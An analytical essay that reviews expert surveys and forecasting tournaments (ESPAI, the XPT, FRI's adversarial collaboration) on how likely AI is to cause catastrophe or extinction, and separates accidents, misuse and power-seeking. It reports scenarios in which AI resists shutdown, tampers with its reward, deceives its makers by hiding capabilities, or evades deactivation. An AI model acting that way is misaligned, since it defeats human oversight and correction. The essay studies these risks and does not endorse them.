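None of this requires the program to seek power. It only chooses how much water goes where. It can't copy itself or stop an engineer from closing the canal, and it has no information about engineers. Russell's point about survival and resources applies only if the program can plan ahead, account for the possibility that somebody will intervene, and prevent it. Suppose it plans for two days, an engineer will close the canal after the first, and it could lock the gates to stop her. It would get 400 units of electricity by locking the gates and 200 otherwise, so the same objective now favours taking control.

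Without the lock, the harm lasts until somebody notices and closes the canal. An accident of this kind could therefore threaten humanity only if the damage was done before anyone could react, or if nobody could undo it.

### How important and how hard

Of the 1,322 people who judged in 2023 whether the argument points at an important problem, 13% placed it among the most important problems in the field, 41% called it very important, and 32% called it moderately important. Another 9% said it was real but not important, and 5% said it wasn't a real problem. A majority considered it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems in AI. About three in ten thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems, about three in ten thought it less valuable, and 39% were in the middle. The 2023 respondents rated the problem as more important and more difficult than respondents did in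 2016.

The 54% in the top two categories may not all worry about accidents. Respondents judged the whole passage, which contains both the claim about omitted variables and the claim that capable systems will acquire resources, and some may have been persuaded by only one of them. The passage also doesn't mention extinction, so a researcher who has watched a video site recommend ever angrier clips because they keep people watching could call this a very important problem without thinking that anyone will die of it.

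Another group of questions in the 2023 survey separates the two claims better. Between 649 and 667 respondents rated how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some leading AI systems in 2043. According to the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", and 69.1% that they would frequently surprise humans. The lowest-rated trait was "take actions to attain power", the only one whose median answer was below an even chance.

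So researchers find surprising behaviour, which could lead to an accident, much more believable than power-seeking. This is perhaps the best evidence in ESPAI that accidents could account for much of the extinction estimates, but it is still weak, because surprising behaviour is usually harmless. Also, someone who gives power-seeking AI a 20% chance, and thinks one such case in four would end in catastrophe, already gets 5% without counting any accidents.

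Michael and colleagues (2022) came closer to asking about accidents directly in a survey of computational linguists, whose results *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* summarises. They asked whether "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" might plausibly lead this century to a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% of the 327 respondents agreed. The wording fits a program that launches missiles on a false alarm at least as well as it fits an AI takeover, and it leaves out most misuse, where people make the decisions. But a respondent could call a catastrophe plausible whether they thought its probability was 1% or 50%, so the 36% can't be compared with an extinction estimate.

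### How well researchers know the arguments

Respondents can picture power-seeking the way safety researchers do only if they know the argument for it. Severin Field tested this knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded.

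Instrumental convergence is the usual name for the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field found that 63% of the experts had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and that 21% knew it well or fairly well. His abstract describes the 21% as those who had heard of it, which understates the experts' familiarity with the term. They knew the broader alignment problem better, though a third had at most heard of it. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term.

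People can have the idea without knowing the term, and 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. However, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field sees two camps, one that thinks of AI as a controllable tool and one that thinks of it as an uncontrollable agent.

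Some people in the tool camp also worry about catastrophe. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 37% agreed that AIs will have no goals of their own. These figures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of respondents must have agreed with both. The overlap would be about 28% if the two beliefs were unrelated, but people who held one were less likely to hold the other. Those who held both probably mainly fear misuse, accidents or structural decline, rather than an AI that seeks power for its own ends, although a few might think that even a tool could grab resources to finish a job somebody gave it.

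Field also collected written answers about the biggest misconception regarding catastrophic AI risk. The ones he published show the same variety. One respondent thought that people wrongly expect the danger to come from rogue AI instead of structural harms that accumulate slowly. Another blamed "evil corporations". A third doubted that current methods will ever produce AGI but thought people could deploy AI where it doesn't belong, such as "a neural model directly controlling a vehicle", which would be a small-scale accident. Field published only a selection of the answers, so we can't tell how common each view is.

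He also wanted to know which accounts of the danger, or threat models, experts find convincing. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts: the piece by Russell that ESPAI quotes, a warning by Bill Joy mainly about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use. Respondents found Russell's text the most plausible, but the differences were small and not statistically significant, and none of the texts clearly changed respondents' beliefs.

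At this stage 87 people were left, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a very large effect. The texts also differ in author, style and subject, and none presents an accident without power-seeking, or power-seeking without an accident. Even if Russell's text had clearly won, Field could not have told whether readers liked his point about omitted variables, his point about resources or his tone.

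Respondents who were more familiar with the research tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well or better, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. He may be right, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, and he recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship.

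### Why so few name extinction first

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Portfolio, only about 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. In the 2024 round of ESPAI, by contrast, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance.

The two results are compatible, and would be even if they differed far more. Suppose all 4,000 researchers think there is a 10% chance of extinction at some point, and are nearly certain that fake videos will disrupt elections within five years. If they all name fake videos as their main concern, nobody names existential risk, although the median probability is 10%. Now suppose instead that 3% of them are sure AI will kill everyone and the other 97% think it impossible. Then 3% name existential risk and the median is zero. The open question measures how often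 extinction comes to mind first, which puts hardly any limit on how likely people think it is.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds a related pattern in the 2023 results contradictory. If he thought there was a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, he would have "extreme" concern about it, and he does. He has a point, since a 10% chance of losing eight billion people, taken literally, amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than anyone expects deepfakes to cause.

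Individual researchers may still have answered consistently. In 2024, 51% gave at least 10% on the general extinction question and 46% were seriously concerned about one of the misaligned-AI scenarios, and these could largely be the same people. Others may expect extinction by a different route, such as an engineered virus, and about 70% were seriously concerned about dangerous groups with powerful tools. The concern ratings also cover only the next thirty years, while the general extinction question has no deadline, so someone worried about the 22nd century could consistently give 10% and express little concern.

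The 3% is harder to explain, even allowing for the different sample. Some researchers may care less about harms that seem remote, or prefer to name a problem they can do something about. Others may not fully believe the 10% they would write in a questionnaire, which would fit with the fact that many ESPAI respondents give round numbers.

### Why concern can't be converted into a share of the risk

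A scenario's share of an extinction estimate is the chance that it happens, times the chance that it then ends in extinction, divided by the total estimate. A concern rating doesn't provide any of these three numbers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that a scenario may concern people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. Many disastrous outcomes would also fall far short of extinction.

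A hypothetical researcher gives extinction from AI a 5% chance in total. She is 95% sure that false information will spread widely, but sees one chance in 100,000 that this would lead to extinction, so it adds about 0.001 percentage points to her total. She gives a catastrophe from wrongly set goals a 10% chance, with one chance in five that it would cause extinction, which adds 2 points. She may well rate both as extreme concerns, but wrongly set goals account for 40% of her extinction estimate and false information for about 0.02%. Using the 2024 concern figures as weights, 83% for false information and 46% for wrongly set goals, would wrongly make false information seem nearly twice as likely to cause extinction.

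Experts' concern about a risk can differ from how severe they rate it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an MIT study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to its 2023 survey, so one could check whether respondents most concerned about wrongly set goals also gave higher extinction figures than those most concerned about engineered viruses. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,345 rated the scenarios and 2,637 answered an extinction question, so at least 1,204 did both. The comparison would have to allow for people who are worried about everything. Even a strong link between concern about wrongly set goals and higher extinction figures wouldn't show how many of those respondents feared an accident, because an AI that builds weapons to protect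 itself fits the same scenario.

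## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. ESPAI's respondents mostly give numbers without reasons, but XPT participants also had to explain and defend theirs. They typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Their written rationales describe some of the catastrophes they had in mind, including several accidents.

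### Four months of debate

The XPT had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table contains AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so she probably swapped the two numbers. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and they didn't necessarily build AI systems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed nobody "with substantial expertise in machine learning" among the participants he met.

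The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage FRI merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team could read another team's arguments. Every team summarised its members' main arguments in a joint rationale, and FRI gave prizes for good rationales.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither group changed the other's views much. A 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, also changed few minds. McCluskey thinks the XPT spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements,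 such as when AGI would become dangerous if nobody had aligned it with human aims.

Forecasts for 2100 were also hard to score, since nobody can check them for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) name slow feedback as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and their score depended on those predictions.

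Suppose a superforecaster thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100. She predicts that the median forecast will be 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so she scores almost perfectly, although her own forecast is about 16 times the superforecasters' median. This scoring method gives her no reason to hide an unusual opinion, but only the separate prizes for rationales could reward her for noticing a route to catastrophe that everyone else has missed.

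### What the two AI questions counted

FRI asked about two outcomes by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of all humans die within five years, which would be more than 800 million people today. Extinction means that the human population falls below 5,000, so a few thousand people could survive it. Neither question counts disempowerment or most structural decline. For example, a permanent AI dictatorship over a living population would count in ESPAI's general question but not here.

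The extinction question, as Hadshar gives it, asks for the probability that AI "will cause" this outcome. Participants also had longer resolution details, but the short wording is enough to settle some cases and to show where others depend on the meaning of "cause":

- An AI takes over and kills most of humanity within five years. AI caused this catastrophe on any reading, and it is an extinction if fewer than 5,000 people are left. A takeover that leaves people alive is neither.
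- Terrorists release a pathogen that an AI designed for them. As with the cult's disease in ESPAI's question, this counts on a loose reading of "cause" but perhaps not on a strict one.
- An agent recklessly pursuing some task disables power grids and water supplies around the world. No human chose this, so AI is the obvious cause, even though people die of thirst, hunger and disease. It could easily be a catastrophe. It could hardly be an extinction, because far more than 5,000 people already live without a grid.
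- Software mistakes a harmless signal for an attack and starts a nuclear war. If the software itself launches the missiles, AI caused the war on most readings. If an officer trusts the false alarm and launches, there is a human decision between the AI and the deaths, as there is with the terrorists.

Several teams discussed nuclear war when forecasting these questions, which suggests that they thought it could count. Those who dismissed the danger argued that nobody would give AI control of nuclear weapons. In the passages that Hadshar quotes, nobody argues that such a war wouldn't count.

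The same war could also count towards the XPT's separate question about nuclear catastrophe. If many participants had counted it twice, the named risks might have added up to more than the total. The superforecasters' medians for biological, AI, nuclear and natural catastrophes by 2100 add up to about 8%, while their median for a catastrophe of any kind was 9.05%. That isn't strong evidence against double counting, because medians for separate risks needn't add up to the median for the total, and the total includes risks that FRI didn't ask about.

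### The forecasts

These are the medians, with "experts" meaning the AI experts only:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' 3% isn't far from the 5% that machine-learning researchers gave in ESPAI's 100-year version, which also counts disempowerment, and that could explain part of the gap. The superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the experts'.

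Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure, the reciprocal score, gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. The superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this could simply be because they belong to a small social circle whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

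Participants made their final forecasts by the end of October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went back to a few of them in May 2023, and most didn't want to change their answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. This gives little reason to prefer either group's extinction figure, and some reason to treat both as out of date.

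### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Practically any extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe. If no more than 10% of people died in any five-year period, at least 0.9¹⁶, or about 18%, of the original population would remain after 80 years. Subtracting the extinction forecast from the catastrophe forecast therefore gives roughly the probability of a catastrophe that leaves at least 5,000 survivors. This is 1.75 percentage points of the superforecasters' 2.13% catastrophe forecast, and 9 points of the experts' 12%.

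Accidents would fit this gap well, because after a power failure or a mistaken nuclear launch, no AI would be trying to kill the survivors. Astral Codex Ten mentions an "unintentional" catastrophe as one explanation for the gap, but its example is an AI that helps terrorists build a bioweapon, which is misuse. Its other two explanations involve a hostile AI that either loses a war against humans or defeats them and lets them live. The gap alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

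Comparing AI with other dangers helps somewhat. The table gives the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100, and the last column shows the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Share of catastrophes ending in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
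| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests this may be because an AI "can deliberately hunt down survivors". If superforecasters had mainly pictured AI setting off nuclear wars by mistake, they should have considered AI catastrophes about as survivable as nuclear ones.

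A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves for accidents. Suppose that a share f of AI catastrophes are as deadly as nuclear ones, with 1.85% of them ending in extinction, and that all the others end in extinction for certain. To match the superforecasters' medians, f has to satisfy

0.0185f + (1 − f) = 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 0.178

This gives f ≈ 0.84, so accidents no deadlier than nuclear war could make up as much as 84% of the catastrophe forecast, or about 1.8 percentage points. But they would make up only around 9% of the extinction forecast, or about 0.03 points (1.8 × 0.0185). If the other catastrophes were less than certain to end in extinction, both shares would be smaller.

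The medians come from separate questions, so the 9% shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Still, most of the superforecasters' extinction figure probably comes from something deadlier than nuclear war. That could be a power-seeking AI or an accident that reaches everyone, such as a lasting change to the atmosphere.

Outside the tournament, researchers at the think tank RAND also concluded that people would survive a nuclear war started by AI, as one of them explained in Scientific American. They took pandemics more seriously, because a combination of pathogens could perhaps be made almost completely lethal. But even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To meet the XPT's definition of extinction, which has a limit of 5,000 survivors, it would have to kill about 99.99994%.

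The forecast share of AI catastrophes that end in extinction also rises with time. It is 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100 for the superforecasters, and 6%, 22% and 25% for the experts. Forecasters may have expected early disasters to come from accidents or misuse, and later ones from systems powerful enough to cause extinction. But a forecaster who considered only hostile AI could produce the same pattern if she expected the first takeover attempts to fail.

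FRI also ran a survey after the tournament in which participants assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.225% in the tournament. On the survey's assumption, they gave extinction from any cause 1%. Their median probability for AGI by 2070 was 13%, so futures with AGI by then account for about 0.13 × 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, of the 0.225%. That leaves nearly 0.1 points for futures in which AGI comes later or never, and perhaps a little more, because the 1% includes causes other than AI. Some of this remainder could come from accidents with simpler systems, but it could just as well come from a takeover by an AGI built in 2080.

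### What the teams wrote about mechanisms

Hadshar's footnotes quote the rationales of nine teams, which FRI numbered 336 to 344. These rationales often mention power-seeking. Team 341's AI expert argued that an AI trained to maximise a reward would usually find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. People who noticed would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI could protect its reward only by stopping them. Team 338 likewise mentioned "a deliberate attempt by the AI system to remove a threat". Team 342 worried about rival AGIs fighting each other for control, with humans dying "as a byproduct".

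One member of team 337 doubted that AIs would have any reason to attack people. If AIs did get involved in human affairs, the forecaster argued, it would probably be "to control and not destroy", because humans could be useful to them. This argument supports a low XPT forecast but not a low risk of disempowerment, so the same person might have given a much higher figure in ESPAI.

Accidents also come up, mostly in two forms. The first is the failure of a critical system. Team 340 treated narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, as a danger separate from AGI, and listed energy, the internet, food supply and finance among the areas where it could do harm. Team 337 pointed out that militaries adopt new technologies they "often fail to understand", which makes nuclear war through AI more likely. Team 338 thought that armed forces might use AI in responding to a suspected nuclear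 attack, wrongly believing that this would reduce false launches.

One forecaster in team 344 considered almost exactly this accident and rejected it. The forecaster argued that nuclear warfare is slow enough that AI's speed would bring no benefit, while using AI would add substantial risk "due to the misinterpretation of sensor input", as opposed to "any kind of internal motivation". This is the clearest evidence in the published rationales that someone considered an accident without power-seeking and still gave a low forecast. The estimate included such accidents at close to zero because the forecaster expected people to keep AI away from the weapons.

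In the second form, an AI pursues a task without regard for people. Team 338 imagined one that removes oxygen from the air to stop metals from corroding. Team 343 described an AGI that "does not intentionally destroy humanity" but cools the planet until hardly anything can live on it, because servers work better in the cold. Oxygen and temperature are variables that the objective leaves out, like the towns' drinking water in Russell's argument. Either change would also reach remote survivors. But people would try to stop an AI from removing the world's oxygen, and it would probably have to overpower them to succeed. Accidents on this scale are therefore hard to separate from power-seeking.

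Team 341 told a story that combines nearly all the pathways. A careless military program builds a virus called Stuxnet II, after the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, and trains it to start a nuclear war against a hostile country. The virus passes its test, hides how much it has learned, and then launches a real attack to prove itself. Its makers wanted a weapon but did not intend to start this war, and the virus deceives them without trying to take control of anything.

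The quoted passages rarely mention misuse, and none describes terrorists killing people with an obedient AI. Team 336 mentioned a pathogen released "either accidentally or intentionally by an AI", which includes accidents and hostile AIs but not hostile humans. A passage from team 343 expresses doubt that any actor, human or otherwise, could build a biological weapon that kills 10% of humanity. Participants may have avoided the subject. FRI's funders were worried about spreading dangerous information, so FRI left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them only in the survey afterwards.

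Other passages describe an AI that could kill everyone but don't say why it would. Team 336 wrote that a superintelligent AI could design "all kinds of ways to exterminate us", and team 338 wrote that AGI might develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. Either scenario could be part of a takeover, an accident or a terrorist plot.

The material that FRI gave participants may have directed them towards power-seeking. According to a participant quoted in the comments on Hadshar's post, the question documentation mentioned the estimates of two philosophers, Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. Ord's figure is for "unaligned artificial intelligence". Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of a chain of steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

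1. By 2070, people can build AI systems of the relevant kind at a feasible cost (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but look attractive anyway (40%).
4. Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage, for example more than a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about 14%. Another commenter recalled that perhaps one person in eight in his group had copied Carlsmith's model and put in their own numbers. The model has no step for accidents without power-seeking, so their answers left those accidents out, although the XPT question counted them.

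### Objections that cover only some pathways

Forecasters with low estimates offered several reasons why AI wouldn't kill everyone. Each is stronger against some pathways than others.

| Objection | Against power-seeking | Against misuse | Against accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in remote places would survive | Strong, unless the AI has a reason to hunt them | Strong for most weapons | Strong for wars and blackouts, weak for a changed atmosphere |
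| AI would have no motive to kill everyone | Partial | None, since people supply the motive | None, since no motive is needed |
| Humans would notice and fight back | Good if the takeover is slow | Partial | Weak if the damage takes minutes |
| Nobody will give AI control of nuclear weapons | Partial, since it might break in | Little | Good for nuclear accidents only |

The most common argument against extinction seems to have been that people in remote places would survive. Team 344 noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in tribes without outside contact. Team 343 compared such people to raccoons and said an AGI would have no reason to exterminate either. These are good reasons to give extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe, but they hardly affect the catastrophe forecast, because an event can kill 10% of humanity without killing anyone in remote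 places.

Team 339 went further and concluded that an AI "would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction". This follows only if the AI has to kill people one by one or place by place. In Team 338's scenario, the AI removes the oxygen without focusing on humans.

The argument from motive doesn't fully answer power-seeking either, since the AI in Bostrom's example kills people for resources without any ill will.

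Team 336 expected a hostile AGI to need control of mines, chip factories and robots, and thought the world's militaries would try to stop it while it was acquiring them. This is plausible for a takeover that takes years, but the argument doesn't apply to two automated systems that exchange missiles within minutes. Members of several teams expected humans to stay in charge of such decisions, and one in team 338 wrote that a human "will always be kept in the loop". That would prevent some accidents if the human had enough time and information to overrule the machine.

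### What a selection of arguments can't show

The published quotations were selected at least twice. Teams condensed their members' arguments, and Hadshar then chose passages to illustrate the main ones. Her footnotes show that some XPT forecasters considered accidents, but not how many did or how much of anyone's forecast came from accidents.

Some teams are also quoted much more than others. Of the 37 footnotes that quote arguments, 15 quote team 337 and only four quote team 340, which made the clearest distinction between narrow AI and AGI. Team 337 may have written more. Most passages don't give the author's own forecast, so a reader can tell whether an argument was meant to support a higher or lower forecast, but not whether its author put the risk at 0.01% or 20%. Even the direction can be wrong. Hadshar notes that the original rationale listed the cooling of the planet as an argument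 for lower forecasts.

People who wrote nothing are missing. In an account that another reader copied into the comments on Hadshar's post, one participant said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. He also remembered a member who thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided on it. A near-zero forecast from such a person reflects no judgement about accidents or any other mechanism, but it counts towards the median like every other forecast.

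Nobody seems to have published a count of the full set of rationales by mechanism. A useful count would record every pathway mentioned in each participant's own text, with "no mechanism given" as a separate category. The forecasts of people who mentioned accidents could then be compared with those of people who didn't. This would show whether mentioning accidents went along with higher extinction forecasts, but not what probability each person gave to accidents.

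### Percentages and odds

FRI's companion experiment with members of the public raises doubts about small probabilities in general, and Katja Grace had to respond to it when defending ESPAI's 5%. According to a commenter on Hadshar's post, FRI's report gives a median of 5% for people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million for those who answered in odds, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

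The people who answered in odds ("1 in X") had also seen examples of rare events, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Either way, the people who answered in percentages probably didn't hold a firm view anywhere near 5%.

XPT forecasters were in a better position. They had months to think, and the superforecasters gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, for extinction by 2030 even though they were answering in percentages. But earlier forecasts may have influenced the experts. The same commenter lists seven that participants saw in the background material on AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and suspects that this kept the experts' median close to 5%. He also points out that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetings, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have been more worried to begin with.

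The format could matter even more in a survey that asked about each pathway separately. Someone who thinks all four main pathways are very unlikely might enter 1% for each because it is the smallest whole percentage above zero. Accidents would then make up a quarter of the 4% total. If asked for odds instead, the same person might give 1 in 1,000 for a takeover and 1 in 10 million for an accident, so accidents would add a ten-thousandth as much to the total as takeovers.

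## Later forecasting panels and the reasons they recorded

After the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran two more projects in which people explained their forecasts. In April and May 2023, 22 people spent eight weeks debating whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Their debate produced separate probabilities for deliberate and unintentional extinction, which neither ESPAI nor the XPT offers. In the spring of 2026, FRI asked a larger standing panel about AI disasters of different sizes. Those answers show which causes forecasters expect when a disaster kills 50 people rather than causing extinction.

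### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The 2023 project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) calls the two groups "skeptics" and "concerned". The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given extinction from AI by 2100 a probability below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected each of them to give more than 10%. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because FRI picked people from the two ends of the range of opinion, the results leave out everyone in between.

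Participants debated on a forum and in fortnightly video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of its size in 2022) or the population stays below one million. FRI considered a wider definition but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for a permanent dystopia, so an AI that rules over billions of living people doesn't count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after moving some of the probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

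The rule about causes is more explicit than ESPAI's wording. AI counts as the cause of a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believe that it "would not have occurred without post-2022 developments of AI technology". The panel couldn't meet after an extinction, but forecasters can still use the rule to decide what to include. A plague made by a cult counts if the cult couldn't have made it without recent AI. So does a nuclear war that begins when an officer believes a false alarm from warning software, if the software dates from 2023 or later. Accidents count if they kill everyone or leave a world that never recovers, but most accidents wouldn't be that severe.

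### How the answers changed with the outcome

These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 1% | 32% |
| Any of six bad outcomes | 7.6% | 35% |

The six bad outcomes are three kinds of extinction, a halving of the world's population, and two kinds of severe decline in wellbeing, in which people's average rating of their lives falls below 4 out of 10.

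After eight weeks of argument, the two groups' forecasts still did not overlap. The highest forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously that spring.

Widening the outcome from existential catastrophe to the six bad outcomes raises the sceptics' figure about 60-fold but less than doubles the concerned group's. Most of what the sceptics fear would therefore leave survivors. Much of it is probably misuse, because they gave a 4% chance to a severe decline in wellbeing caused by people misusing AI, twice the concerned group's figure. Some sceptics also expected wars, mass deaths or economic disasters from which humanity would recover. Accidents would fit that description well, but the survey combined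 them with misaligned AI in its other item on wellbeing, so the share due to accidents is unknown.

Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of the six outcomes will happen by 3023, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group puts almost all of this before 2100. The sceptics gave 12% for the 22nd century and 20% for the eight centuries after it. (These medians come from different people, so they add up to more than 30%.)

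The sceptics' reasons suggest that they had power-seeking in mind. Their later dates alone wouldn't show this, since a constant yearly risk of accidents would also put most of the danger after 2100. One sceptic, to whom FRI gave the alias James, argued that it would take a long time to build a superintelligence, longer for it to become misaligned, and longer still for it to try to kill everyone. An accident caused by a faulty warning system could happen without any of these steps. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

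### Separate odds for intentional and unintentional extinction

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked everyone about three ways AI might cause extinction by 2100, worded so that they wouldn't overlap. The last column shows how many times higher the concerned group's median was.

| Cause of extinction | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
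| AI causes it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

Unintentional extinction makes up 3 of the concerned group's 15.5 points, or 19%, and a sixth of the sceptics' 0.06 points. Each median comes from a group of about 11 people, so one or two different participants could have changed these shares substantially. Even so, this is much more direct evidence than a comparison of XPT thresholds, because FRI asked about unintentional extinction. Participants who had thought about AI risk for weeks gave it a small but real share.

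The unintentional category doesn't exactly match the accident pathway, however. A concerned participant, Riley, expected misaligned systems to seize energy and materials and to kill people partly through "side-effects on humans and due to large infrastructure projects". Those deaths might be unintended, but a power-seeking AI would have caused them. Conversely, an AI that decides to kill people because this is the quickest way to finish a narrow task acts intentionally, but it might not be seeking power.

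The ratios suggest that participants mostly pictured very capable systems even in the unintentional case. The two groups disagreed about when AI will far surpass humans and what goals it will develop. Neither dispute matters much for a program that misreads a sensor, so if participants had thought of such programs when they read "unintentionally", the groups' forecasts should have differed by less than the actual factor of 300. For misuse, where people supply the goals, the forecasts differed by a factor of only 17. If this reading is right, accidents without any power-seeking make up less than 19% of the concerned group's extinction figure.

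### Questions that would change people's minds

FRI wanted to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's forecasts for 2100. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on another four. For every crux C, they gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe, U, if it did. FRI then worked out what they must believe if C doesn't happen from

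P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 28%. If it doesn't, her estimate has to fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%. FRI rated a question highly if it had a fair chance of changing a forecast a lot, so a question about an alarming event that almost certainly won't happen scored low.

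The question whose answer would most reduce the disagreement between the groups was much like Alice's. Participants forecast whether the evaluation group METR, or a similar one, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Learning the answer would narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about one point, mostly because concerned participants would lower their estimates if no such group reached that conclusion.

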